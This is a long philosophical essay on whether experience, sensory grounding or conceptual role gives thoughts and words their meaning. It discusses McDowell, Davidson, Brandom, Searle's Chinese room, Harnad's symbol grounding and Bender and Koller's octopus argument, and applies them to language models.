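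Davidson also denied that he had given the senses no role in justifying beliefs. He wrote that the senses produce perceptual beliefs, which have "an ultimate evidential role", though people may revise them in the light of further experience, memory and general knowledge. Liang asks on McDowell's behalf how experience without content could give anyone a reason to revise. Davidson could answer that "further experience" just means further perceptual beliefs. The woman who thought she saw a red bird on the fence walks into the garden, comes to believe that the thing is plastic, and drops the earlier belief because the two conflict. This is a fair description of what happens when people look again, but McDowell would point out that her only reason for the new belief is how it fits with her other beliefs.

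Part of the disagreement may be over the word "reason". *Reasons for Belief* (Ginsborg 2006) considers someone who believes that it has rained because the streets are wet. When he asks himself what to believe, his reason is the fact that the streets are wet. When a friend explains why it was rational of him to think it had rained, she cites his belief that the streets are wet, and her explanation works even if they are dry. Ginsborg holds that Davidson's slogan uses "reason" in the friend's sense, and that experiences as McDowell conceives them can't be reasons in that sense. Davidson could then agree that the fact that the streets are wet is the man's reason for thinking it has rained, as long as he has that reason by believing that they are wet. McDowell thinks that seeing the streets makes the fact available to the man before he has made up his mind.

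The main part of Davidson's reply explains content by what he called *triangulation*, in which two people respond to the same thing and to each other. A child makes a noise like "table" in situations that seem alike to her. Her teacher, who also finds certain situations alike, encourages the noise when a table is present and corrects it when one isn't. Many things helped to cause the noise, including the light on the child's retina and the carpenter who built the table. Triangulation narrows these down to the kind of cause that both people keep singling out, and Davidson says that this kind of cause constitutes the content of the word. Being corrected also gives the child the idea that what she thinks can differ from what is true.

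Davidson did not claim that this was enough. Fish in a shoal react to one another's movements. Some monkeys give one call for snakes, another for eagles and a third for lions, and monkeys that have not seen the predator run, climb or hide according to the call. Davidson credited none of these animals with judgements, because he thought that they lack language and that only creatures that can communicate whole thoughts can grasp the idea of objective truth.

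Liang objects that if the child and her teacher differ from the monkeys because they interpret each other, and interpreting already involves thinking with content, then the account assumes what it was meant to explain. Davidson's best answer is that none of these abilities has to come first, because the child's noises, thoughts and grasp of what the teacher means become rich enough to count as speech, thought and understanding at the same time. This removes the circularity, but it also shows that his position is less simple than its reputation suggests. Davidson held that causes fix content only within a practice of interpretation, and he did not explain how to build that practice out of causes.

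### Brandom's observers

Robert Brandom thinks such a practice gives McDowell everything he legitimately wants. As Brandom reads him, McDowell requires a constraint on thought that is both external and rational. Brandom accepts this requirement and argues that people can meet it without treating experience as a reason.

A trainer can teach a parrot to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot then responds reliably to its surroundings, as a thermometer does, but it reports nothing. A human observer who says "That's red" may be no more reliable than the parrot, but she understands what her remark implies. She is committed to the thing being coloured and not green, she can use her remark as a reason for other claims, and she will withdraw it if someone tells her that the lamp has a red bulb. Brandom calls this the difference between *sentience*, the capacity to feel and perceive, and *sapience*,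 the capacity to deal in reasons. Her report is empirical because red things reliably prompt it, but it gets its content from its place in the giving and asking for reasons.

Experience plays no separate role in this account. Brandom's *No Experience Necessary* (2000) distinguishes empiricism about knowledge, about meaning and about the mind, and counts McDowell as an empiricist about all three. In Brandom's alternative, a listener who can see the object checks the speaker's report against the fact. From the listener's point of view, the world constrains the report both causally and rationally, and Brandom sees no need for the constraint to be visible from the speaker's point of view.

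McDowell replied that this only moves the problem to the listener. She must be aware of the fact herself before she can compare anything with it. If she too is just a reliable responder whose reports someone else assesses, she isn't aware of the fact either, and a third person would have to supply it.

The regress is less damaging than it looks. A banknote has value because people accept it from one another, even though nobody gave it that value first. Brandom could likewise say that content comes from speakers assessing one another, with no speaker starting the process. McDowell could still object that seeing the thing's redness never gives any of these speakers a reason. That is a defect in Brandom's theory only if content needs such a reason.

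### Wright's objections

In 1996, Wright went through McDowell's reasoning and asked at each step whether anything forced McDowell to take the next one. He did not defend a rival theory.

He began with the image of frictionless spinning, which he thought didn't suit a view that requires causal input and still treats experience as "the source but not the arbiter" of empirical beliefs. A sceptic may object that beliefs could fit together perfectly whatever had caused them. Wright doubted that this should worry coherentists, because it assumes that truth is a fit with something outside the system, an idea he thought they should give up. His reply doesn't help Davidson if Brons is right that Davidson's coherentism concerns only justification. But McDowell's own charge isn't about scepticism, so the image of friction gives it little support, and the charge depends instead on his premise that causes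 can't fix content.

Wright wrote that this premise can look oversimplified as well as dogmatic. It seems to take no account of beliefs about electrons and other things that never show up in experience, and it has to leave room for externalism. In Münster, McDowell endorsed Sellars's view that observations support the rest of our picture of the world and also depend on it, so a belief about electrons can be indirectly answerable to experience. He can accommodate externalism by saying that surroundings help determine content but are not enough to determine it. He has no comparable answer to the charge of dogmatism, beyond his doubt that anyone can explain content in natural terms.

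Wright also says this premise leads McDowell to the view that the world consists of thinkable facts, since a cause that can't settle what a belief is about can't settle what an experience is about either. Anyone who finds that view hard to believe has a reason to reconsider the premise.

Next Wright questioned the idea that perceptual justification works like inference. When a detective infers that the butler did it, something he already accepts supports something new. McDowell treats seeing in nearly the same way, except that an experience that something is so takes the place of the earlier belief. But perhaps nothing needs to play that role. A man who remembers his childhood telephone number simply recalls it, without reading it off an inner appearance and then endorsing it. He may be justified because he has good grounds for trusting his memory. If eyesight is similar, neither coherence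 nor experiences justify perceptual beliefs.

McDowell appeals to ordinary talk, in which someone asked why she thinks a thing is square may well answer that it looks square. Pietroski warns that this answer isn't obviously a reason. People also say "it looks square" when they are hedging. McDowell's stronger reply would be that Wright has explained why a belief might be respectable but not how it is about the thing in view. Only someone who already accepts that content requires reasons from the world can make this reply.

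Lastly, Wright asked why an experience that can justify must involve concepts at the time it occurs. It could instead be an event that anyone with the right concepts would have to take as showing, say, a desk, even if a creature without concepts could have the same experience. McDowell could then avoid concluding that a creature without the concept of pain cannot have in its consciousness just what we have when we are in pain, a conclusion Wright thought did "great violence" to ordinary thinking about infants and animals. McDowell already holds something similar about facts, that they are conceptual because people can think them but exist whether or not anyone does. Wright saw no obstacle to treating experience the same way, and was surprised to find no clear reply in the book.

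McDowell's principle that the senses make no separable contribution to experience would rule out the proposal, but the principle is little more than a denial of the proposal. His later view is much closer to Wright's. On that view, experience presents a bird, for example, in a form that a person can then put into words. McDowell and Wright still disagree about whether a creature that could never put the experience into words might have the same experience.

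### What experience might add without concepts

Gareth Evans held that experience has content that does not depend on concepts. McDowell objected that a thinker could not revise the link between such an experience and her judgement, so the link could not be rational. Pietroski answers by distinguishing two judgements. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines may be unable to avoid judging that they look unequal, but she can still refuse to judge that they are unequal, and nothing in Evans's theory rules this out.

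Christopher Peacocke, who developed Evans's approach, tried to show why the link between experience and judgement is rational. An experience of a thing as square is correct only if the thing is square, so if someone's eyes are working properly and she relies on the experience, her judgement will be true. McDowell compares her to a skilled cyclist taking a bend. An expert can explain why the cyclist's body should be at that angle, but the explanation doesn't become the cyclist's reason. The comparison works well for the question of what justifies her judgement *for her*, although Pietroski suspects that people have some reasons they could not state without a good deal of philosophy or psychology. It is less effective for the question of what her judgement is about, because an experience that is correct only if the thing is square already connects her with the thing's shape, whether or not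 she could cite the connection.

Koons (2004), in *Disenchanting the World*, argues that McDowell's theory has the same problem as the theories it was meant to replace. If concepts can't apply to raw sensations, making sensation conceptual doesn't help, because the difficulty returns with the light that strikes the eye. McDowell must therefore extend the conceptual to trees and tables. Koons considers two ways a tree could be conceptual. It could have a place among someone's beliefs and skills, but then people with different beliefs would experience different things, and the world couldn't determine which concepts they should use. He illustrates this with the philosopher Paul Churchland's imaginary people, who feel high and low "caloric pressure" where we feel hot and cold. Or the tree could be conceptual in itself, as if the conceptual were a kind of stuff it contained, which Koons dismisses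 as magic.

McDowell should choose the relational answer and deny that it weakens his position much. A carpenter who measures in inches rather than centimetres hasn't made the length of the plank a matter of choice. Koons could fairly object that caloric is not just another unit, because it was supposed to be a fluid and no such fluid exists, so Churchland's people are mistaken every time they touch a stove. But they can discover this, as physicists did, when their theory of heat doesn't fit their other observations. McDowell can call that rational constraint by the world, provided he accepts that it often works through long revision rather than in a single glance.

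This brings him close to the theory that Koons builds from Sellars's early papers. A child first learns to respond to the noise "blue" much as a dog learns to respond to "bone". The word becomes a concept when she can also use it in reasoning, including about blue things that are not present, and when people can discuss how to use it. If a child says "Green thing!" at a tomato, they tell her she is wrong. Over generations they revise whole theories, and responses that began as mere effects of the world become subject to standards of correctness. Koons concludes that some causal links count as rational ones. McDowell would presumably ask Koons, as he asked Brandom, how the people who correct the child see that the tomato is red.

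Carl Sachs thinks that both Brandom and McDowell neglect the body. Syndicate's *Two Connected Philosophical Puzzles* is a symposium on his book *Intentionality and the Myths of the Given* (2014), with his replies to critics. He asks us to imagine iron bars that can reason. They respond reliably to oxygen by rusting, and they give and ask for reasons, so on Brandom's theory they could observe oxygen, even though they feel and want nothing. One critic, Ramirez, replies that Brandom's observers have to look in the right direction with their eyes open and be reasonably sober, conditions that an iron bar can't meet. Brandom could also accept that the bars observe oxygen. If they really did argue about oxygen and respond reliably to it, it isn't obvious what else they would need in order to be talking about it.

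Sachs proposed that there are two kinds of directedness towards the world. One belongs to language and reasoning, and the other, which he called *somatic intentionality*, belongs to the body's skilled dealings with things, as when we shape a hand to a cup before thinking about the cup. He meant bodily skill to give thought its contact with a world we do not make. Two other critics, Buccella and Springle, objected that if the body constrains thought only causally, it gives thought no better contact with the world than raw sensation does, and if it provides reasons without concepts, it is another form of the Given.

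Sachs replied that the body supplies no reasons, but that having thoughts about objects at all depends on it. He gave up the idea of two separate capacities after other critics pointed out that it made every perceptual judgement a combination of two unrelated activities, like chess-boxing. He now prefers to speak of two dimensions of one capacity.

In Syndicate's symposium, Eric Morton defends McDowell by arguing that only someone who pictures the mind as an inner space will insist that the constraint come from outside all concepts. On McDowell's view, a successful experience includes the fact itself, which is not just another belief. Sachs replies that this fills the world with far too many facts, since people also think about numbers, souls and God. The objection seems overstated, because McDowell says that facts are present in successful perception, not in every thought. But Morton himself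 questions whether McDowell's relaxed idea of nature is believable.

Sachs uses Davidson's triangle to sketch how bodily skill could help thought to be about objects. In the triangle, two creatures, such as a child and a teacher looking at a table, learn to track the same things by tracking each other. McDowell could accept this description. He agrees that the table acts on both of them and, as an externalist, that this matters to what they think. But he denies that a purely causal link can settle what a judgement is about, however many people it involves and however carefully they correct one another. If he is right, Davidson and Brandom have described creatures whose reports we can match to the world but who are not judging anything about it. Otherwise, a judgement can be about a table even though the table never gives anyone a reason, and the argument from the self-contained game fails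 whatever the truth about experience.

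## The view that symbols need a sensory connection

Davidson's child learns the word "table" with a table in front of her, whereas the computer programs of the 1970s had the word but no sensory contact with tables. John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding, however good its answers were. Harnad concluded that a system's symbols could mean something to it only if its senses connected them with things. Searle and Harnad both wrote before *Mind and World*, and they were arguing against the theory that thinking is only manipulating symbols according to rules.

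### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they held general information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the story.

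Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People pass him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching some shapes to others and handing certain shapes back. He doesn't know that the batches are a story, background information and questions, or that the shapes he hands back are answers. He eventually follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding.

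The argument also applies to language models. Given unlimited paper and time, a man could do a model's multiplications and additions by hand and produce a fluent Chinese reply that he couldn't read.

Critics at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered this *systems reply* by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

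This answer proves less than Searle thought. He inferred that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does, but a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can run out of memory while the laptop has plenty to spare. Searle considered the idea that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but his critics deny this. His stronger point was that their only reason for believing in a second understander was that the answers were good, since the dispute was about whether good answers are enough. The Chinese room therefore undermines the inference from good answers to understanding, but it doesn't show that the system understands nothing.

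A group at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle pointed out that this *robot reply* concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, and he thought the additions wouldn't help. Suppose he sits inside the robot and works as before. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands no Chinese.

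Harnad accepts Searle's argument against the computer but rejects it against the robot. Anyone can run a program, so Searle can do everything that the computer does, but he can't do everything that the robot does just by following rules. Harnad (2024) writes in *Language Writ Large* that Searle could become the chatbot but not the robot. The robot's camera turns light into signals, and a man who only handles the resulting symbols is doing part of the robot's work, so his failure to understand doesn't settle whether the robot understands. This answers Searle's objection but gives no positive reason to think that the robot's symbols mean something. Searle thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain. He allowed that other materials might have the same powers, but he didn't say what those powers were.

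### Getting off the merry-go-round

In his 1990 paper, Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens that explicit rules combine and rearrange based only on their shapes. Someone must also be able to interpret the whole system as being about something. The shapes are arbitrary. If a programmer replaced "Leeds" with "xqz" throughout a railway timetable program, it would plan journeys just as well. The passengers know that the symbol stands for a city in Yorkshire, but the program doesn't use that fact. The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how a symbol's interpretation could belong to the system itself instead of depending on people like the passengers.

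Harnad's learner with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary is on what he called a "merry-go-round", passing from one meaningless string to another. People who decipher ancient scripts sometimes succeed by comparing word frequencies and guessing what a king would have wanted to carve on a monument. They can do this because they already have a language and know something about kings. Someone learning Chinese as a first language has nothing to compare the patterns with, and Harnad thought that a purely symbolic model of the mind was in the same position. He added in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature would not help. He gave no separate argument for this, and a defender of language models will want one, because a literature contains many patterns that a dictionary lacks.

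Connecting a finished symbol system to a camera would not be enough, according to Harnad, since most of the work lies in picking out which things in the world a symbol refers to. He proposed that the system should build up its symbols from the senses in three stages:

1. An *iconic representation* is an internal copy of the pattern that a thing casts on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. By comparing such copies, the system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are.
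2. A *categorical representation* keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever the system might confuse with them, such as donkeys. A neural network could learn these features by trial, error and correction. The system attaches the name "horse" to the result.
3. A *symbolic representation* combines names that already have this sensory backing. If "horse" and "stripes" have it, then "zebra" can simply be "horse" and "stripes" together, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight.

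Harnad thought that meaning required more than the first two stages. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a system that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears is only responding reliably, like Brandom's parrot. The system must also combine its names into propositions about category membership, and be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Harnad held that if it can do all this, its symbols have meaning of their own, though he granted that this did not guarantee what he called subjective meaning.

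One objection is that many categories, such as Wittgenstein's example of games, have no features common to all their members. Harnad answered that horses must share something detectable, or people couldn't recognize them as reliably as they do, whereas more abstract categories such as games could be defined in words. The later success of image-recognition networks supports his claim about horses.

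A footnote about gold raises a harder problem. Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Harnad imagined that everyone had learned the word "gold" from samples of fool's gold. He thought "gold" would still be the right word for what people had been trying to pick out all along, and that they could later correct the features they used to identify it. But then their sensory detectors would respond to one substance while their word referred to another. The senses may be necessary for the word to refer at all, but something else must help determine what it refers to.

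### How many words need grounding

If some words have to get their meaning from outside the dictionary, how many must do so before definitions can supply the rest? Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, a study Harnad co-wrote, answered this for four English dictionaries. They treated each dictionary as a network with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. They counted only content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and ignored words such as "a" and "not". The method works in the same way on a dictionary of five words:

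- *pony*: a small horse
- *horse*: a big animal
- *animal*: something like a horse
- *big*: not small
- *small*: not big

Removing every word that no definition uses, which here is only "pony", leaves four words that the researchers call the *kernel*. These words form two circles, since "horse" and "animal" define each other, and so do "big" and "small". A learner who knows neither word in a circle can't learn either from the dictionary, so she needs to know at least one word from each circle already. The circles share no words, so she needs at least two.

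Two words are enough if she chooses them well. Suppose she knows "animal" and "small". She can look up "big", then use "big" and "animal" to learn "horse", and then use "small" and "horse" to learn "pony". Any other pair with one word from each circle also works. If she knew only "horse" and "animal", she couldn't learn the other words, because she would know neither "big" nor "small".

In symbols, let $V$ be all the words in the dictionary, $U$ the words she already knows and $\mathrm{Def}(U)$ the words she can reach from them through definitions. $U$ is a *grounding set* if $U \cup \mathrm{Def}(U) = V$, and a *minimal grounding set* is one of the smallest possible size. In a real dictionary a huge number of circles overlap, and nobody knows a method that finds the smallest set quickly for every possible dictionary. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found these sizes:

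| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Even after several days of computation, the figures for the two larger dictionaries may be slightly above the minimum. All four figures also rely on large simplifications, since the researchers used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order. Nobody could learn English in practice from 373 words and a copy of the Cambridge dictionary, but in principle only about one word in a hundred would need a connection outside the dictionary.

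The researchers also compared the words in different parts of the dictionary. Kernel words are more frequent than the rest, and people learn them younger, as one would expect if children learned them from experience and used them to learn other words. The evidence on concreteness is less favourable. Most kernel words belong to a *core*, whose words are defined entirely by one another, as "big" and "small" are in the toy dictionary. Core words are on average about as concrete as the words outside the kernel, yet they made up between 51 and 84 per cent of the smallest sets. If people had learned the words in these sets by having things pointed out to them, one might expect more of the words to stand for things one can point at.

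This research shows how few words a learner must get from outside a dictionary, but it doesn't show that those words must be learned through the senses. Any complete dictionary must contain circles, since it has finitely many words and defines each of them with others. A learner therefore needs some other way to learn at least one word from every circle. Harnad further claims that direct experience is the only way to begin, which requires an argument beyond the circularity of definitions.

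### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar worry to language models in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It manages small talk well enough, until she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what she should do.

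Bender and Koller call the marks or sounds of language its *form*. They take meaning to be the relation between a form and a *communicative intent*, what the speaker wants to achieve by using it. Such intents usually concern things outside language. They conclude that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". *Symbols and grounding in large language models* quotes this conclusion and calls arguments like this extremely compelling, but treats the question as open.

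Newer language models have weakened the story more than the argument. Bender and Koller gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its replies would not have helped someone facing a bear. Current models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can answer that these models were trained on a great deal of writing about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. That is fair, but it means the octopus may have failed because it had so little text. The claim that no amount of text would be enough has to rest on the premise about form and intent.

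A learner whose data contain only form may still be able to find out about more than form. Astronomers receive only light from distant stars, yet they have worked out what the stars are made of. People's intentions leave traces in what they write, just as chemical elements leave traces in starlight. Bender and Koller could reply that astronomers already knew about chemical elements from laboratories on Earth, whereas a language model starts with no knowledge at all. Harnad draws the same contrast between learning a second language and learning a first. The octopus is in an easier position than a language model, because it has senses and a lifetime's experience of the sea. It would match a text-trained model only if it had never experienced anything except the messages.

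It is also doubtful that meaning depends so closely on intent. Someone may write "the bank is closed" to make a friend hurry or to explain why she has no cash. Her purpose differs, but either way the sentence is true only if the bank is closed. Bender and Koller themselves distinguish a sentence's conventional meaning from what a speaker intends on a given occasion. A model could be poor at working out why people say things and still produce sentences that are about banks. Other critics dispute the premise more directly. Piantadosi and Hill think much of meaning lies in relations between concepts, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a word can refer through the history of its use among speakers.

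### Harnad on language models

Harnad gives his current view in *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4. He distinguishes *direct sensorimotor grounding*, which a learner gets by perceiving and handling things, from *indirect verbal grounding*, which she gets from descriptions. Suppose a woman is stranded alone on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. She has to learn by trial and error which features mark the safe ones. If someone who already knew were with her, he could tell her, provided she knew what his words for the features referred to.

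Indirect grounding therefore depends on earlier grounding, and Harnad argues that some of that grounding must be direct. Since a text-trained model has no direct grounding, he concludes that it has no grounding at all. It can still teach a person the meaning of a new word, as a textbook can, because only the learner needs to have grounded the words in the explanation. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad points out that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, learned enough through her other senses to ground a first stock of words, and that she could have learned the rest by chatting with GPT.

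This reasoning works well for definitions, but language models mostly learn by predicting words from their context. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues themselves stress that being told what a word refers to is different from inferring it from how people use it. Harnad needs to show that inference from context also requires some words that are already grounded. This is plausible for children, who usually hear words while looking at things, but his critics dispute that it is true of a machine trained on much of what people have written.

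Harnad admits that the models' abilities surprised him, and he offers several hunches about what might explain them. Perhaps the pattern of what people say and don't say across an enormous body of text resembles the world in a way that no single sentence does. A network that learns categories also represents members of the same category as more alike and members of different categories as less alike, much as people see two greens as more alike than a green and a blue that are equally far apart in the spectrum. And if Noam Chomsky is right that the deepest rules of grammar are limits on what people can think, a model trained on text would pick up those limits too. Harnad believes that such regularities can keep a model's sentences sensible without connecting its words to things.

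The first hunch helps Harnad's opponents. If the patterns in text resemble the world, a model trained on text may contain something like the icons of his 1990 theory. He can repeat that resemblance isn't meaning, since he said the same about icons. But icons were the first step towards meaning in that theory, so he needs to explain why resemblance acquired through the eyes can be a first step when resemblance acquired through text can't. His best answer is that eyes let a system pick out a particular horse and act on it. This makes recognising and acting on things more important to his theory than resemblance.

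In 1990 Harnad also wrote that neural networks have the advantage of not facing the grounding problem, as long as they aren't meant to be symbol systems. A language model is a neural network that takes in and produces symbols, so it isn't obvious that his original problem applies to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière restated the problem for a network's internal vectors and called it the Vector Grounding Problem.

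Harnad's view concerns whether symbols mean anything to the system that uses them, so it doesn't predict that ungrounded systems will perform badly. In 1990 he wrote that if symbols alone could do everything people wanted from a machine, there would be no reason to demand that they mean anything to it. *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding* records a similar answer he gave to a critic who argued from the norms that govern language use. He said that meaning and understanding are matters for theories of human cognition and don't concern how well a tool functions. Excellent work from a language model therefore doesn't refute him, but what the models can and can't do with text also gives his thesis little support. Its main support is the claim that only the senses can give words their first connection with things.

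### Harnad and McDowell

People use "grounding" for several relations. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) distinguish contact through the senses and movement, reliable channels that carry information from the world, and participation in a community that gives and asks for reasons. Harnad is mainly interested in contact through the senses. McDowell is interested in reasons, but he wants perception itself to supply them, so he is not satisfied with Brandom's community of speakers who correct one another.

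Harnad describes the link between a sensory representation and its object as "a purely causal connection". He considers this a strength because the connection doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. For McDowell, a link described only as causal can't yet give a thought its content. Light from a horse forms a pattern on the retina, the pattern produces an icon, a detector responds to some of the icon's features, and the system outputs the name "horse". Each effect is like the dent in McDowell's wax tablet, which gives the tablet no reason for anything.

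Harnad agrees that neither the icon nor the detector means anything by itself, and says that meaning comes when the system combines its names into propositions. McDowell would ask how combining them could help. Suppose a chessboard had sensors and motors that moved a piece whenever a real bishop walked into the room. The moves would still combine according to the rules of chess, and some would now have causes outside the game, but none would be a claim about a bishop.

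Harnad's best reply is that the woman on the island, unlike the chessboard, learns from her mistakes. Eating the wrong mushroom makes her ill, and she gets better at sorting mushrooms as a result. Whether she sorts them correctly doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. McDowell could accept this and still distinguish two effects of the illness. It might simply change how she responds to spotted mushrooms, as it would for a rat. Or she might remember what she ate and conclude that the spotted ones are poisonous, in which case the illness is her reason for thinking so. Harnad's theory of detectors and feedback describes only the first effect.

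A machine could therefore meet Harnad's demand for a sensory connection and still fail McDowell's test. A mushroom sorter on a farm might have a camera, a mechanical arm and a network trained on the results of chemical tests. It labels mushrooms "spotted", "white" and "safe", and can combine these labels into new categories. Its labels have the causal connection that Harnad wants. But if a new light bulb makes every mushroom look yellow, the machine sorts them differently. It can't consider whether the light caused the change, and the camera's output is never a reason for it to accept or withdraw a label.

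Harnad would not say that this machine understands mushrooms. His full test requires a robot that can do everything a person can do with words and objects, for a lifetime. Such a robot would wonder about the light bulb and tell people why it had changed its mind. McDowell might well agree that it was a thinker, but he would still deny that a list of its detectors and what triggers them explained how its thoughts could be about mushrooms.

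A case where a system passes McDowell's test but fails Harnad's is more disputable. One example is a thinker whose only contact with the world is a telegraph line. It treats messages as people telling it things. When a harbour master reports that a ship has docked, it gives up its belief that the ship is at sea, and when his reports conflict with everyone else's, it stops trusting him. His report is a reason that comes from outside its own thinking. Yet it has never perceived a ship or anything that could help define one. It might ground "dot" and "dash", but on Harnad's theory "ship" would mean nothing to it.

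Harnad would call the case impossible, because the thinker would have to understand the harbour master's words before it could take them as a reason. McDowell might also reject it, since he follows Kant in holding that thoughts are empty without what the senses deliver. But his argument about the self-contained game doesn't rule it out. That argument requires that something other than a judgement can give the thinker a reason, and the harbour master's message is not one of the thinker's own judgements.

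## The view that relations among concepts are enough

The thinker at the end of the telegraph line has never perceived a ship, but it can reason about ships. It knows that they float, carry cargo and need harbours. Many philosophers would say that a thinker who can do this has the concept of a ship, or most of it. They accept *conceptual role semantics*, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its *conceptual role*, the part it plays in thinking. If they are right, a system might learn a good deal of meaning from text.

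### Meaning as a part in reasoning

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses the word "brother" as an example. Someone who understands the word will infer "Sam is a brother" from "Sam is a male sibling", and then infer "Sam has parents". A complete list of such inferences would give the word's meaning.

Logical words suit the theory best. In a 1987 paper (partly reprinted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*), the philosopher Gilbert Harman considers a concept that combines two thoughts into a third. The concept means "and" if the two thoughts obviously imply the third and the third obviously implies each of them. It's hard to see what else anyone would need to mean "and".

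Scientific terms are a more interesting case. As Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, points out, nobody learns "force", "mass" and "momentum" from definitions in simpler words, because no such definitions exist. Students learn these words together, by using them to solve problems. For Block, a circle of terms like the one that trapped Harnad's dictionary learner is a normal part of physics. (Harnad could answer that physics students have also pushed and lifted things.)

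The theory also explains how two terms for the same thing can differ in meaning. Someone may believe that table salt dissolves in water and doubt that sodium chloride does, though they are the same substance. If a term's meaning were just the thing it refers to, her doubt would make no sense. On a conceptual role theory, the two terms differ in meaning because she reasons with them differently.

*Inferentialism, Australian-Style* traces the approach to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. Sellars thought the relevant moves include not only those from one sentence to another but also *language-entry* moves, as when a person sees a tomato and says "That's red", and *language-departure* moves, as when she says "I'll shut the window" and shuts it. His successors disagree about how much of this interaction with the world belongs to a concept's role.

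### Roles inside the skin and outside it

Harman understood a concept's role broadly, to include its relations to things in the world, even things in the past and future. A concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in seeing red things, and a concept is the concept of danger partly because of how it affects what people do. Inference matters even for colours, since green can be a sign that a fruit isn't ripe.

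Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, preferred roles that begin with sensory input and end with bodily movement, leaving out external objects such as the tomato. Philosophers call these roles *short-arm*, and they call Harman's *long-arm*. Some define the roles more narrowly and count only moves between sentences.

Block confines conceptual role to the head because of Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its rivers and taps. Block imagines that his trousers are on fire beside a swimming pool, and that the same is happening to his exact duplicate on Twin Earth. Each thinks, "Water, thank God, puts out fires," and jumps in. Block's word "water" refers to H₂O and his duplicate's refers to XYZ, but what goes on in their heads is the same and explains why both jump. Block calls this shared aspect of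 meaning *narrow*. His theory has two factors, a conceptual role inside the head and a separate relation to things outside it, which some other theory has to explain.

The role still has some influence on reference. Block writes that it "determines the nature of reference without determining reference itself". Saul Kripke suggested that Moses might have been an Egyptian fig merchant who made up the story of the burning bush. Most people conclude from this that Moses didn't do what the Bible describes, rather than that there was no Moses. Block takes this to show that people use the name for whoever has the right causal connection with their use of it, and he counts that as a fact about the name's role in their thinking. But only history can determine which man that was.

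Harman wanted one factor instead of two. Block objected that if Harman's roles extend far enough into the world to handle cases like Moses and Twin Earth, their outer part is simply a theory of reference. Neither philosopher holds that relations among internal states fix everything about meaning. Rapaport comes much closer to that view in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*. He argues against Searle that syntax is enough for the semantics a computer needs, and identifies an expression's meaning with its role in the complete system of expressions.

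### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) applied the theory to text-trained models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They objected that Bender and Koller's octopus argument assumes that reference determines meaning, although many ordinary words suggest that it doesn't.

People know what "justice" and "wit" mean, though neither word has an obvious referent. They can think about a perpetual motion machine or an accordion the size of an aphid, though nobody has built either. They can also reason that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio.

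Postage stamps are their best example. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Few readers will have thought of these before, but they will easily accept them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that it will be delivered. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

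Piantadosi and Hill think a language model that assigns high probability to people putting stamps on letters to have them delivered has learned part of the role of the concept of a stamp. They think a model can learn such roles from text because human concepts produced the text, much as one can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite a 1980 result in the mathematics of dynamical systems, which shows that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a process that varies in many dimensions from a record of a single changing quantity. Text might similarly be a limited record of thought that still preserves much of its structure.

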